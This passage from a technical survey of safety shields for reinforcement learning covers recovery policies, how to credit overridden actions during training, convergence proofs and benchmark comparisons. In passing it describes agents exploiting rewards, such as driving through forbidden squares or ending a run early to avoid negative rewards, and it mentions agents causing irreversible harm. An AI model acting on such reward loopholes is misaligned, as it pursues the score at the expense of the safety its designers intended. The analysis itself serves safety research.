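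This calculation assumes an exact model and no further disturbances. A single disturbance is harmless if the system stays in the region, because recovery restarts from the new state. But repeated disturbances could keep the system outside the safe set indefinitely.

Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated the method in simulations of a linear system with two variables and of a nonlinear vehicle. The program must solve two optimisation problems at every step, though it can solve the first while the learned policy computes its proposal. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (2022) reduces this computation by training a neural network to approximate h_PB.

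### Violations that a return can undo

In all of these methods, success means that the state returns to the safe set. For some violations, returning ends the harm. Where the speed limit is 50 km/h, a car that slows from 60 to 50 is then as safe as one that never exceeded the limit, although it was more dangerous while speeding. The danger is lower when the excess is smaller and shorter, so a bound on the total violation is useful.

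A collision is different because backing away from the wall restores the distance but does not undo the damage to the car or the injury to a person it hit. The collision may also have bent a wheel or broken a sensor, so the model used to plan the return may no longer describe the car accurately.

The equations do not distinguish between these cases, and many simulators don't either. In one of Goodall's obstacle tasks, a forbidden square lies on the straight line from the start to the goal. PPO with a penalty for violations earned a return of 34.2 there, the highest of the five methods, with a safety probability of 0%. Reaching the goal is worth 30 points, so the simulated point must have entered the square and carried on to the goal, which a real car could not do if the square were a building. On the one-dimensional road, the same method also scored 0% for safety because it broke the speed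 limit, which a real car could correct by slowing down.

A slack variable has the same weakness. If the constraint is that the car must not touch the wall, a slack of 20 cm means the car is 20 cm inside the wall. The optimiser treats this as a moderate violation and computes a path out, although a real car would already have crashed.

When harm is irreversible, designers can put the edge of the safe set well before the point of damage. If the rule requires 5 m of clearance, a car that stops 4 m from the wall has broken the rule but damaged nothing, and a recovery method can bring it back. The buffer must be wide enough for the largest violation possible during recovery, and the learned policy cannot use any of that space. Contact with the wall should remain a hard constraint.

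Software agents can cause both reversible and irreversible harm. An agent can restore a file it deleted if there is a backup, but it cannot take back a password it has sent to a stranger. The repair plans in the study by Li, CH-Wang and colleagues can help only with reversible harm.

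## Training a policy whose actions are overridden

An override protects the system but complicates training, because the reward results from the action the system carried out rather than the one the learned policy proposed. The training program needs a rule for which of the two actions to credit with that reward.

### Which action to record

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction and has three choices. The detour earns 5 points and waiting earns 2. The shortcut would earn 10, but it crosses an icy ramp, so the shield rejects it and the backup policy makes the robot wait instead. The program keeps a table of each action's estimated value, and the learned policy usually proposes the action with the highest estimate.

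If the program records the proposed action, it enters every attempt at the shortcut in the table with the 2 points for waiting. The estimate for the shortcut falls to 2, and the policy learns to take the detour. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes this option as, in effect, making the shield part of the environment.

If the program records the executed action, the same attempt counts as data about waiting. The estimates for waiting and the detour become correct, but the estimate for the shortcut never changes. If that estimate starts at 10, or if a neural network produces 10 by generalizing from similar actions, the policy keeps proposing the shortcut and earns 2 points each time.

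The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless recommends training the critic, the network that estimates values, on the executed action. Otherwise the critic assigns outcomes to actions that the system never applied. This recommendation is right if the critic is meant to estimate the effect of each action itself. If the critic is trained on the proposed action, it estimates the reward that the whole shielded system receives after that proposal, which changes whenever the shield does. For example, if a better model later lets the shield allow the shortcut, old records that give the shortcut 2 points will be wrong, but records of executed actions will still be valid.

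On-policy methods learn only from actions drawn from the current policy, so they have to record the proposed action. Suppose the policy proposes the shortcut 98% of the time and each of the other actions 1% of the time. If the shield replaces the shortcut with waiting, the robot waits 99% of the time. Treating all those waits as the policy's own choices would give waiting about 99 times too much weight. Off-policy methods can learn from actions from other sources, so they can record either the proposed or the executed action and treat the shield as an expert to imitate.

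*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records both. It trains the critic on the executed action a_exec, and passes the next proposal a′ through the safety filter before estimating its value. Leaving out some details, the critic's target is

y = r + γ[Q(s′, a′_exec) − α log π(a′ | s′)].

The first term in the brackets must be computed with the executed action. The second term, which rewards the policy for varying its proposals, must be computed with the proposed action, because the policy sampled that action.

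### A penalty for rejected proposals

A program can also subtract points whenever the shield changes an action. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy trains on the reward

r − ‖a − a_exec‖,

so the penalty is the distance between the two actions. The program records the proposed action for the policy and the executed action for its model of the dynamics, since the model has to learn what real actions do.

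With a recovery-based shield, this penalty does not lower the best achievable return if the backup policy always picks the same action in the same state. Any policy can be changed to propose the backup action wherever the shield would reject its original proposal. The system then carries out the same actions and earns the same rewards, but the distance between proposed and executed actions is always zero. In practice, a policy that explores at random will still keep away from the shield's limit, because small variations near it trigger penalties.

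Designers who borrow the penalty formula for a recovery-based shield have to rescale it, or the penalties may outweigh the task's rewards. Take the car from the earlier example, travelling at 20 m/s with a wall 52 m ahead. If the learned policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the shield substitutes full braking at 5 m/s², and the penalty is 6. If it proposes 0.9 m/s², the shield accepts the proposal and the penalty is zero. With a filter that made the smallest sufficient correction, the penalty for the first proposal would have been less than 0.1.

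### Why RECREG gives rejected actions a value of zero

Goodall and Belardinelli worry about a shield that is still learning. Early in training, it may let the robot take the shortcut a few times, so the table records a value near 10 for it. Once the shield improves, it blocks the shortcut, but the policy may keep proposing it.

RECREG therefore updates the table even for actions that the robot does not carry out. Its rule is a masked version of the Bellman operator, the standard formula for improving a table of values:

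(BQ)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)] if a is permitted in s, and 0 otherwise.

The maximum runs over all next actions a′. An action is permitted if its eventual risk, assuming the safest possible policy acts afterwards, is below the per-step risk ε_t. While the backup policy is still learning, the program uses the current backup policy's risk instead. After an override, it moves the rejected action's value towards zero and makes a second update for the action that the backup policy took.

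Recording the proposed action, as Recovery RL does, works in the junction example, although Goodall and Belardinelli write that it would not solve their problem. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten rejected proposals bring the shortcut's estimate from 10 to below the detour's 5, compared with seven under the mask. The two methods differ more when the backup action earns a high reward. If waiting earned 6 points, recording the proposed action would bring the shortcut's estimate to 6 as well, and nothing would train the policy to stop proposing it. The mask reduces the estimate to zero, so the policy learns to propose waiting instead.

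### The argument for convergence

Applying the masked operator to any two tables of values multiplies the largest difference between matching entries, D, by at most γ. For a rejected action, both resulting tables contain zero, so the difference is zero. For a permitted action, the rewards cancel and the remaining terms differ by at most γD.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, applying the update repeatedly converges to the same table from any starting table. After 100 rounds, at most 0.6% of the initial error remains with γ = 0.95, and at most 37% with γ = 0.99. Goodall and Belardinelli use both values in their experiments.

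A learning agent cannot compute the expectation exactly, so it adjusts the table entries slightly after each observed step. The paper's Theorem 3 states that the table still converges with probability 1. The proof requires the agent to update every entry infinitely often and the learning rates to shrink at a suitable pace. Once the shield's decisions become correct, the updates are ordinary Q-learning with a fixed mask, and the effect of earlier mistakes fades.

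The experiments do not quite meet these conditions. Goodall and Belardinelli list learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1 with no decay, and constant rates keep the estimates fluctuating around the final table. The proof also uses one fixed mask, which fits a risk budget divided into equal shares. If the budget shrinks during the run, the shield may permit an action at step 3 and reject the same action in the same state at step 300, so the table would need to include the remaining budget as part of the state.

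If the shield estimates risks by simulation, a small probability δ of error remains in every check. The proof then limits the final error in the table to

δR_max / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward. With the listed δ of 0.0001 and a largest reward of 1, this is 0.04 for γ = 0.95 but 1 for γ = 0.99. In the bridge-crossing task, where a run can earn at most 1 point, the second limit is uninformative.

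The final table also undervalues some states. In the bridge crossing, the robot has a 4% chance of making a random move instead of its chosen action. Every action next to the lava therefore has a risk of at least 0.8%, while equal shares allow only 0.0125%. The mask sets the value of every action there to zero, including the backup policy's, although the robot could probably walk away and still reach the goal. This did little harm here, as RECREG earned almost the full return.

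### When rewards are negative

Theorem 3 assumes that no reward is negative. This assumption matters for the claim that a policy which picks the highest-valued action will propose only permitted actions. If every permitted action has a negative value, the policy will pick a rejected action with a value of zero instead. The shrinking argument works for rewards of either sign.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal ten steps away. Ignoring discounting, walking to the goal is worth −10. A cliff edge is one step away in the other direction, and stepping off it has a value of zero because the shield forbids it. Walking to the edge is therefore worth −1, so the robot goes there instead. It proposes to step off, the backup policy moves it back, and the cycle repeats, so the robot never falls but also never reaches the goal.

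The rewards in Goodall and Belardinelli's media-streaming task are −1 for adding packets fast and 0 for adding them slowly. The masked operator's final table for this task is simple to work out:

| Action | Value if permitted | Value if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| slow | 0 | 0 |
| fast | −1 | 0 |

The best value in every state is zero, so a permitted "slow" is worth 0 + γ × 0 = 0 and a permitted "fast" is worth −1 + γ × 0 = −1. Updating the table therefore leaves it unchanged. Only one table has this property, so learning must converge to it. The learned policy proposes "slow" even when the buffer is almost empty and "fast" is the only permitted action.

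The shielded system still does well, because the backup policy adds packets fast whenever the shield rejects "slow". This also loses the fewest points possible under the shield's limits. A fast step adds 0.8 more packets on average than a slow one, and each extra packet avoids at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 fast steps later. Choosing "fast" before the shield requires it therefore loses 1 point and saves at most 1 later. RECREG had the best measured return of all methods that met the 96% safety requirement, at −21.7 with a safety probability of 96.1%.

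Without the shield, however, the same policy would not work. Q-learning with no safety measures also learned to choose "slow" almost always, and it had an average return of −0.02 and a safety probability of 0%.

Adding 1 point to every reward would fix the problem here. "Slow" would then earn 1 and "fast" 0, so a permitted "fast" would have a positive value, higher than a rejected "slow". Every run lasts 40 steps, so all policies would gain 40 points and their ranking would not change. In tasks where a run can end early, the extra points would reward the agent for prolonging the run. In those tasks, it is better to leave rejected actions out of the maximum, and to use the backup action's value in states where the shield permits nothing.

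### Training inside the learned model

Goodall avoids the question of credit by training the policy in simulation, where no shield intervenes. The method repeats four steps:

1. The shielded policy controls the real system, and the program records each executed action and its result.
2. The program refits the Gaussian processes to these records.
3. It picks recorded states and simulates the learned policy from each of them for a short time, without the shield.
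4. It updates the policy from the simulated rewards.

In the simulations the proposed action is always the executed one, so an on-policy method can learn from them directly. Goodall uses advantage actor-critic, which compares each result with the critic's expectation:

δ = r + γV(x′) − V(x).

V(x) is the critic's estimate of the reward from state x onwards. If the outcome is better than estimated, δ is positive and the policy becomes more likely to choose that action. The method averages δ over several steps. The simulations are short because the Gaussian processes' errors build up over long ones. To vary the starting points, Goodall also tried dividing the state space into bins and making rarely visited bins as likely to supply a starting state as common ones.

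When a simulated run reaches an unsafe state, the program ends it and sets all later rewards to zero. As with RECREG's mask, this discourages violations only if the lost rewards would have been positive. Some methods in Goodall's results table have negative average returns on mountain car and three of the obstacle tasks, so these tasks must include negative rewards. An agent that expects its remaining rewards to add up to less than zero could gain by driving into an obstacle to end the run.

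Even with positive rewards, the deterrent is much weaker than the shield. If an agent expects 100 more points, a 5% chance of a violation lowers its expected return by 5 points, so it will take that chance for an extra 6 points. The shield allows a risk of only 0.01%. This may be why the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield at the end of Goodall's training, although the shielded system had no violations.

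The shield also limits what the model can learn. The records contain only executed actions, so the model gets no data on the results of rejected ones. In the Hopper test, almost all the data collected after the initial random experience showed a robot standing still. The learned policy could practise hopping in simulation, but the model had little data on the effects of hopping. The "unrestricted exploration" in the paper's abstract therefore takes place in the model, not in the real system.

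RECREG's deep version also trains its policy on imagined sequences. The algorithm printed in the paper has neither the mask nor a cut-off at unsafe states, so nothing in it stops the policy from repeatedly proposing actions that the shield rejects.

### Dependence on the shield

A policy can learn to rely on overrides. *Safety Filtering While Training* does not treat this as a problem as long as the shield stays on after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes three arrangements. If engineers add the filter only after training, the policy may never learn to act safely. If the filter is active during training, exploration is safer but the policy may depend on it. If training also includes a penalty or other information about the filter's corrections, the policy can learn to propose safe actions itself. Goodall's method always uses a shield in the real system but trains its policy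 without one, much as in the first arrangement.

Dependence on the shield matters even if the shield is never switched off, because it exposes the system to errors in the shield's model. In the wet-road example, the shield overestimates how strongly the car can brake. A policy that accelerates until the shield intervenes will get close enough to the wall for this error to cause a crash, while a policy that starts braking by itself 80 m from the wall will stop in time.

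With RECREG's mask, a policy learns to avoid rejected actions when rewards are positive, but it still needs the shield. In states where the shield permits no action, every action has a value of zero, so the policy's choice is arbitrary. These are the most dangerous states, such as the squares next to the lava. The shield makes the robot follow the backup policy there, and without it the learned policy might walk the robot into the lava.

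Other methods aim for a policy that needs no shield after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses advantage functions, which compare an action with what a reference policy would do, to decide when to intervene. This comparison can help when some danger is unavoidable. On the icy driveway, where every action carries at least a 9% risk, a fixed limit of 0.1% rejects every action, but a limit of 0.1 percentage points on the additional risk would allow an action with a total risk of 9.05%.

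Wagener and colleagues report far fewer violations during training than with standard safe reinforcement learning methods. They also report that the final policy performed well and could run safely without intervention. Goodall's policies could not run safely without intervention, but the experiments used different tasks, so they do not show which method would do better on the same system.

Engineers can test whether a policy still needs its shield without switching the shield off. A shielded run is identical to an unshielded one until the first override, so a run with no overrides shows what the policy would have done alone. After 300 such runs in a row, engineers could be 95% confident that the shield would override the policy in fewer than 1% of runs under the same conditions. Removing the shield would still mean losing its guarantee.

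## What the guarantee costs in task performance

A shielded system can earn less reward than an unshielded one because the most rewarding actions are unsafe, because the shield cannot certify some safe actions, or because the backup policy spends time in control without pursuing the task. Suppose a delivery robot would earn 10 points by crossing a frozen pond, 8 by following a canal path and 5 by taking the road. The shield rejects the pond because the ice is too thin to hold the robot. It also rejects the canal path, which is safe, because the backup policy cannot bring the robot off the path within the recovery horizon. The learned policy tries the canal path several times before taking the road, and each time the backup policy turns the robot back. The robot therefore arrives late and earns 4 points instead of 5.

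| Cause of the loss | Points lost | What could win them back |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the pond is unsafe | 2 | a looser safety rule |
| The shield cannot certify the canal path | 3 | a better backup policy, a longer horizon or a more accurate model |
| The backup policy turns the robot round | 1 | a learned policy that goes straight to the road, or a backup policy that heads for it |

Experiments usually report only the total loss in performance. This includes losses from whatever the policy failed to learn, which may have nothing to do with the shield. Comparing tasks and methods can sometimes separate these causes.

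### Returns with a learned model

Goodall compared five methods on ten tasks, with five random seeds each. The table gives average returns at the end of training for every task except Hopper, where the robot only stood still. Dynamic model predictive shielding is a variant of Bastani's shield that plans its recoveries. All three shields had a measured safety probability of 1.000 on every task. The safety probabilities of the two constrained methods are in brackets.

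| Task | Goodall's shield | Bastani's shield | Dynamic model predictive shielding | Constrained policy optimization | PPO with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, stay upright | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 (1.000) | 188.0 (0.910) |
| Cart-pole, keep moving | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 | 8.3 | 32.7 | 32.5 (1.000) | 32.9 (1.000) |
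| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 | −0.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 (0.900) | 33.4 (0.148) |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (0.924) | 33.4 (0.000) |
| Road | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.974) | 22.9 (0.000) |
| Road in two dimensions | 23.9 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 (0.969) | 24.1 (0.073) |

The methods started with different information about the system. The constrained methods were given none. Goodall's shield was given a backup policy and an invariant set but had to learn the dynamics. The other two shields were given the exact dynamics, and because they work only for deterministic systems, Goodall removed the disturbances and sensor noise from their tasks. Goodall's shield therefore had an advantage over the constrained methods but a disadvantage against the other shields.

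Goodall counts seven tasks in which the new shield had the highest return among the methods with perfect safety, but it tied on two of them, Hopper and the first cart-pole task. On obstacles 2 to 4, its lead over dynamic model predictive shielding is smaller than the reported errors. On obstacle 2, for example, the new shield's return is 22.9 ± 5.8, compared with 20.2 ± 13.9. On mountain car, it leads Bastani's shield by 6.2 points, but the error on Bastani's result is 8.2. The 0.2-point lead on the road task is the only one clearly larger than the errors.

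Goodall labels these errors as standard errors, but at least one appears to be a standard deviation. PPO's safety probability on obstacle 3 is 0.148 ± 0.296, which exactly matches the mean and standard deviation of five runs, one at 0.74 and four at zero. If all the errors are standard deviations, the standard errors are about half as large, and the three obstacle results are still too close to show which method performs better.

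In mountain car, poor learning can be mistaken for an effect of the safety rule. The agent gets 100 points for reaching the top of a hill and loses up to 0.1 per step for using its engine. Constrained policy optimization averaged −30.4, so it reached the top in at most a minority of runs. The other methods reached the top despite the safety rule, which only forbids hitting a wall on the far side of the valley.

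### Why speed limits and detours cost nothing here

On the road and obstacle tasks, the agent gets a bonus of 20 or 30 points at the goal and a small reward for every bit of progress towards it. The progress rewards add up to the distance between start and goal, whichever way the agent goes. On obstacle 2, reaching the goal is therefore worth

30 + √(3² + 3²) ≈ 34.2 points.

PPO earned exactly that by driving through the obstacle, but a safe detour of no more than 200 steps would have earned the same.

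The return on the road tasks likewise doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to reach the goal. On the one-dimensional road, an agent travelling at the speed limit reaches the goal in about 30 steps and earns 23 points. An agent that speeds or drives at 15% of the limit earns the same. The shielded agent's return of 23.0 therefore shows that it reached the goal, but not how much the shield slowed it down.

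The same arithmetic gives rough success rates for the obstacle tasks, if failed runs earn a return of about zero. Goodall's shielded agent reached the goal in about two-thirds of runs on obstacle 2, one in seven on obstacle 3 and just under half on obstacle 4. Its average returns are higher than progress rewards alone could produce, so it sometimes reached the goal in all three tasks, and it had no measured violations. Safe routes therefore exist, and the losses must come from certification, time under the backup policy or poor learning. Uncertainty about the dynamics is unlikely to be the main cause, since Bastani's shield used the exact dynamics and did worse.

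### A cart that should have kept moving

The largest performance loss is on the second cart-pole task, where the agent earns 1 point for each step, out of 200, at which the cart has reached a target velocity of 0.1. (In an appendix, the reward is instead for a position of at least 0.1.) Goodall's shielded agent earned 30.7 ± 10.4 and constrained policy optimization earned 152.0 ± 31.2, a gap much larger than the errors.

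The safety rule can explain little of this gap. A pole is no harder to balance on a cart moving at constant speed than on a stationary one. With the usual time step of 0.02 seconds, the cart would travel only 0.4 units in a run, on a track that extends 2.4 units either way from the centre. The learned model cannot explain much of the gap either, because the two shields with exact dynamics earned only 43.2 and 65.1. A more likely cause in Goodall's shield is that its invariant set surrounds a single resting state in the middle of the track. The shield has to certify that the cart can return to that region from wherever it is, and the backup policy steers the cart back there after every override.

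The measured safety of constrained policy optimization, 0.980, equals the bound that Goodall's theorem guarantees for this task. A designer who needs 98% safety might prefer this method for its fivefold return, but the safety measurement has an error of 0.01 and was available only after training without protection. Goodall also set a limit of 0.01 on expected cost for both constrained methods. PPO failed in 19% of runs on the same task, so setting a limit did not ensure that the trained policy met it.

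The safety requirement allowed failures in 2% of runs, but the shield had none in the tests. Some of the lost reward may therefore have come from making the agent safer than required.

A measured safety of 1.000 is also limited evidence. Goodall does not report the number of test runs, but there must have been at least 182 for constrained policy optimization to score 0.995 on mountain car, because a single failure in fewer runs would round to a lower score. If the shield also completed 182 runs without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. This would support the theorem's bounds of 2% and 10%, but not its 1% bound for the two road tasks, and it would not show that failures never happen.

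The runs also come from only five trained systems per task. Even if a quarter of training runs produced faulty systems, there would be a 24% chance that none of the five was faulty.

### RECREG on small tasks

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG's two learning modes on nine combinations of task and rule, with ten seeds each. The results are averages over the last 100 episodes of training. Each cell gives the return, with the safety probability in brackets.

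| Task | Required safety | Q-learning without a shield | RECREG, model-free | RECREG, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −0.02 (0.000) | −21.7 (0.961) | −22.9 (0.985) |
| Bridge crossing 1 | 0.95 | 0.303 (0.368) | 0.998 (0.998) | 0.997 (0.998) |
| Bridge crossing 2 | 0.99 | 0.986 (0.986) | 0.665 (0.995) | 0.681 (0.985) |
| Colour bomb 1, rule 1 | 0.95 | 1.000 (0.000) | 0.911 (0.996) | 0.706 (0.980) |
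| Colour bomb 1, rule 2 | 0.95 | 1.000 (0.076) | 0.935 (0.996) | 0.885 (0.993) |
| Colour bomb 2, rule 1 | 0.99 | 32.7 (0.000) | 21.4 (0.980) | 18.5 (0.986) |
| Colour bomb 2, rule 2 | 0.99 | 32.7 (0.000) | 22.0 (0.978) | 24.9 (0.967) |
| Colour bomb 2, rule 3 | 0.99 | 32.7 (0.000) | 26.5 (0.979) | 23.2 (0.996) |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.989 (0.396) | 0.912 (0.894) | 0.063 (0.984) |

In the colour-bomb tasks, the agent earns points on the coloured squares of a slippery grid. Rule 1 forbids squares marked B. Rule 2 requires the agent to stay for one more step after entering a B square, and rule 3 requires it to reach another marked square within ten steps and remain there briefly.

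RECREG's model-free and model-based modes each met the required safety in five of the nine cases. An appendix lists the target for colour bomb 2 as 0.975 instead of 0.99. With that target, the model-free mode met the requirement in eight cases and the model-based mode in six. The claim that RECREG matched the constraint "in almost all cases" fits the lower target better.

A shield does not always reduce the return. On the first bridge crossing, Q-learning without a shield reached the goal in fewer than a third of runs, while the agent with RECREG almost always reached it. Entering the lava earns nothing there, so avoiding it helps the agent complete the task as well as stay safe.

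On the second bridge crossing, Q-learning with no safety measures was 98.6% safe, just short of the required 99%. RECREG's model-free mode exceeded the requirement, but its return was only 0.665 ± 0.272. The ±0.272 is too large to be a standard error, which could not exceed 0.167 for ten values between 0 and 1, so it is probably a 95% confidence interval. An interval that wide is consistent with about two-thirds of the trained agents nearly always reaching the goal and the others never reaching it.

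On the first colour-bomb task, RECREG also failed much less often than the requirement allowed, in 0.4% of runs under rule 1 against a limit of 5%. Constrained policy optimization failed in 3.1% of runs, still within the limit, and achieved the full return of 1.000. RECREG achieved 0.911, but with an error of 0.174, its range includes the full return.

### Two opposite failures in Mini Pac-Man

The exact mode uses the true transition probabilities, so it can show how much the rule itself reduces return. On colour bomb 2 with rule 3, it earned 26.3 points, about 20% less than Q-learning without a shield. The rule accounts for at most that loss, since the risk budget may also have excluded some useful actions. The model-free mode earned as much as the exact mode, so using learned risk estimates did not measurably reduce return.

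In Mini Pac-Man, the agent earns 1 point for collecting a piece of food while avoiding a ghost. The exact mode scored 0.995 with a safety probability of 0.997, so the rule barely lowers the score an agent can achieve. However, neither learning mode found a policy that was both safe and successful.

The model-based mode was 98.4% safe but collected the food in only 6% of runs. This may be partly because it could allow so little risk. A 1% budget divided equally among 100 steps leaves 0.01% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli list 8,124 simulated futures per check, so a single failure among them gives an estimated risk of 0.012% and the shield rejects the action. An action with half the permitted risk would still fail this check one time in three. A backup policy that has not yet learned to escape the ghost would lead the shield to reject even more actions, because every action would look more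 dangerous than it would with a better backup policy.

The model-free mode collected the food in 91% of runs, but its safety probability was 0.894, far below the target. With 8,124 states, five actions and up to 20 remaining steps, its risk table has about 812,000 entries. If these entries start at zero, every action the agent has not yet tried looks safe. TRPO-Lag, a constrained method that penalises violations, had the same safety probability and a higher return of 0.981, so the model-free shield had no advantage here.

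### Driving and diving from images

The deep version of RECREG gave up much more reward on Safety Gym. The table compares it with unshielded DreamerV3 and with a version of DreamerV3 that uses an augmented Lagrangian method, which adds an adjustable penalty for violations. Violation rates are in brackets.

| Task | DreamerV3 alone | Augmented Lagrangian | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 22.2 (0.056) | 19.1 (0.011) | 17.3 (0.005) |
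| PointGoal2 | 20.6 (0.188) | 12.7 (0.034) | 7.9 (0.021) |
| CarGoal1 | 17.4 (0.084) | 11.2 (0.044) | 7.6 (0.004) |

On PointGoal2, RECREG reduced violations by 89% and return by 62%. On PointGoal1, it reduced violations by 91% and return by only 22%. If the violation rate is the share of steps on which the vehicle breaks the rule, a 1,000-step episode on PointGoal2 still contains about 21 such steps, so the agent lost most of its return without becoming reliably safe.

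The penalty method may offer a better trade-off on that task. Its return was 4.8 points higher, nearly twice the combined error. Its violation rate was also higher, 0.034 ± 0.011 against 0.021 ± 0.018, but that difference is well within the errors. The experiment therefore does not show that RECREG's lower return came with extra safety.

In Seaquest, DreamerV3's return rose from 2,440 ± 400 by itself to 3,140 ± 326 with RECREG. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that following the rule, which forbids being hit, running out of oxygen or surfacing without a diver, is close to playing well. Violations fell only from 5.3 to 4.4 per 10,000 steps, because an agent that plays well already avoids most of them.

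The 30-step deadline for surfacing with a diver is a better test because it interrupts the game. RECREG reduced violations from 17.9 to 2.5 per 10,000 steps and scored 2,700 ± 364. Both increases in score are within the errors, so the shield did not measurably reduce the score, but the results don't show that it improved play. Under this rule, the augmented Lagrangian method had about as few violations as RECREG but scored only 580.

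The position of the hazards may explain the contrast with Safety Gym. A submarine can collect points freely until its deadline approaches. In Safety Gym, the vehicles have to steer around hazards to reach each goal, so a cautious shield would intervene on many of the steps that earn reward.

### Recoveries that also serve the task

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses the time lost when a backup policy ignores the task. Bastani's shield stops a robot in front of an obstacle even if the robot could safely steer round it. The dynamic version checks the learned policy's action in the same way, but when the action fails the check, a planner looks for a better alternative than the backup policy's action.

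The planner searches for a sequence of actions a₀, …, a_n that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{n−1} + γⁿQ(s_n, a_n).

The rewards r cover the first n steps, and the function Q, which the agent learns along with its policy, estimates the reward that follows. Every state on the planned path must be one from which the ordinary backup policy could still bring the system to safety. The system carries out only the first action and then repeats the procedure. If the planner finds no suitable sequence, the backup policy acts. The safety proof is therefore the same induction as before.

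The learned policy also trains on the planner's actions. After each rejection, the program records the proposed action with a large penalty and the planner's action with the reward it earned. The policy can therefore learn how to get around the obstacle as well as not to drive into it.

The paper measures the cost of overrides by recovery regret. Let V\*(s) be the highest return achievable from state s, and Q\*(s, b) the return from taking action b once and then acting as well as possible. An override that executes b has a regret of

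V\*(s) − Q\*(s, b).

Recovery regret is the average of this quantity over the states the system visits, counted as zero where the shield does not intervene. The discount factor gives later visits less weight.

For example, a robot facing a box can steer round it and reach a goal worth 100 points in ten steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the optimal return V\*(s) is 100 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4. If the backup policy holds the robot still for one step, the best remaining return is 89.5, so the override has a regret of 0.9. One such delay hardly matters, but if the learned policy keeps driving at the box and the backup policy stops it each time, the robot never reaches the goal and loses all 90.4 points.

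A standard identity in reinforcement learning makes this connection exact:

lost return = average of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, executed action)] / (1 − γ).

For the robot stuck at the box, the average is 0.904, and dividing by 0.01 gives 90.4. Recovery regret is the part of the average that comes from overrides, and the rest comes from the learned policy's own choices.

### Bounding the regret

Suppose Q differs from Q\* by at most B at any state the planner could reach in n steps, and suppose the planner's objective falls short of its maximum by at most e because the search is limited. The bound follows in four steps:

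1. Taking a₀ and then acting optimally is at least as good as following the plan for n steps and then acting optimally.
2. Replacing Q\* by Q at the end of the plan changes its value by at most γⁿB, because of the discount.
3. In terms of the planner's objective, the chosen plan is at most e worse than the truly best plan.
4. Replacing Q by Q\* at the end of the best plan again changes the value by at most γⁿB.

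Together these give

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a₀) ≤ 2γⁿB + e.

This holds in every state, so it also holds on average. As the search grows, e goes to zero and the bound shrinks exponentially with the planning horizon n.

The third step assumes that the planner is allowed to choose the best plan. If that plan passes through a state from which the backup policy could not recover, the planner must reject it, and the bound no longer applies. In the delivery example, the theorem could bound the 1 point lost by turning round, but not the 3 points lost by avoiding the canal path, which the shield cannot certify.

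The bound shrinks exponentially with n, but the rate is also slow for common discount factors. The experiments used n = 5 planning steps. With γ = 0.99, this reduces the bound by only about 5% (γ⁵ ≈ 0.95), and a tenfold reduction would take about 230 steps. A more accurate Q reduces the bound much faster, and Q should improve during training.

### Fewer overrides at moving gates

The experiments covered five tasks with fixed surroundings and eight with moving obstacles, with five seeds each. In the gate tasks, the goal lies inside one or two rotating circular walls with a small opening in each. These are the results for a vehicle that can accelerate in any direction:

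| Task | Overrides per episode, Bastani's shield | Overrides per episode, with planner | Return, Bastani's shield | Return, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One gate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two gates | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two gates in thick walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |

With Bastani's shield, the backup policy pushed the vehicle back out of the thick-walled gates, and most of the trained agents never passed the first one. Overrides often became more frequent during training, because the policy learned to head straight for the goal, which repeatedly took it toward the wall. With the planner, the vehicle made progress during overrides and needed fewer over time.

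Across all eight moving tasks, the planner reduced overrides by 76%. The paper's stated gain in return over Bastani's shield is 29%, but adding up the returns in its table gives a gain of 41% over all 13 tasks and 65% over the moving ones. The planner's return was lower on mountain car (81.2 against 85.1) and not clearly different with a two-wheeled vehicle among moving obstacles (7.4 ± 3.7 against 6.3 ± 2.1).

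A shield increased the return compared with three methods that only penalise or limit violations. Agents trained with those methods learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles, and had negative returns on every moving task.

Recovery regret doesn't include the reward an agent loses by learning to be too cautious. An agent that has learned to stay far from the obstacle never triggers the shield, but it may never reach the goal either. On obstacle 2, Bastani's shield averaged 0.0 overrides per episode, so its recovery regret was practically zero, yet the agent earned −1.8 points, compared with 20.2 with the planner. The planner's advantage there must come from what the policy learned during training.

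In a further test on the thick-walled gates, planning only one step ahead did not work, while other horizons led to about the same final return. All these experiments used exact, deterministic dynamics. In Goodall's comparison, the planner's return on the moving cart-pole task was 65.1 ± 23.1, far below the 152.0 of constrained policy optimization, so most of that loss remained despite better recoveries.

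### No worse than the old policy

Engineers who replace an existing controller may care less about the best possible return, which they don't know, than about whether the new controller is worse than the old one. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of an earlier policy's behaviour and cannot try anything itself. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) brings shields to this setting, together with a guarantee on performance. The standard guarantee in the field, known as safe policy improvement, has the form

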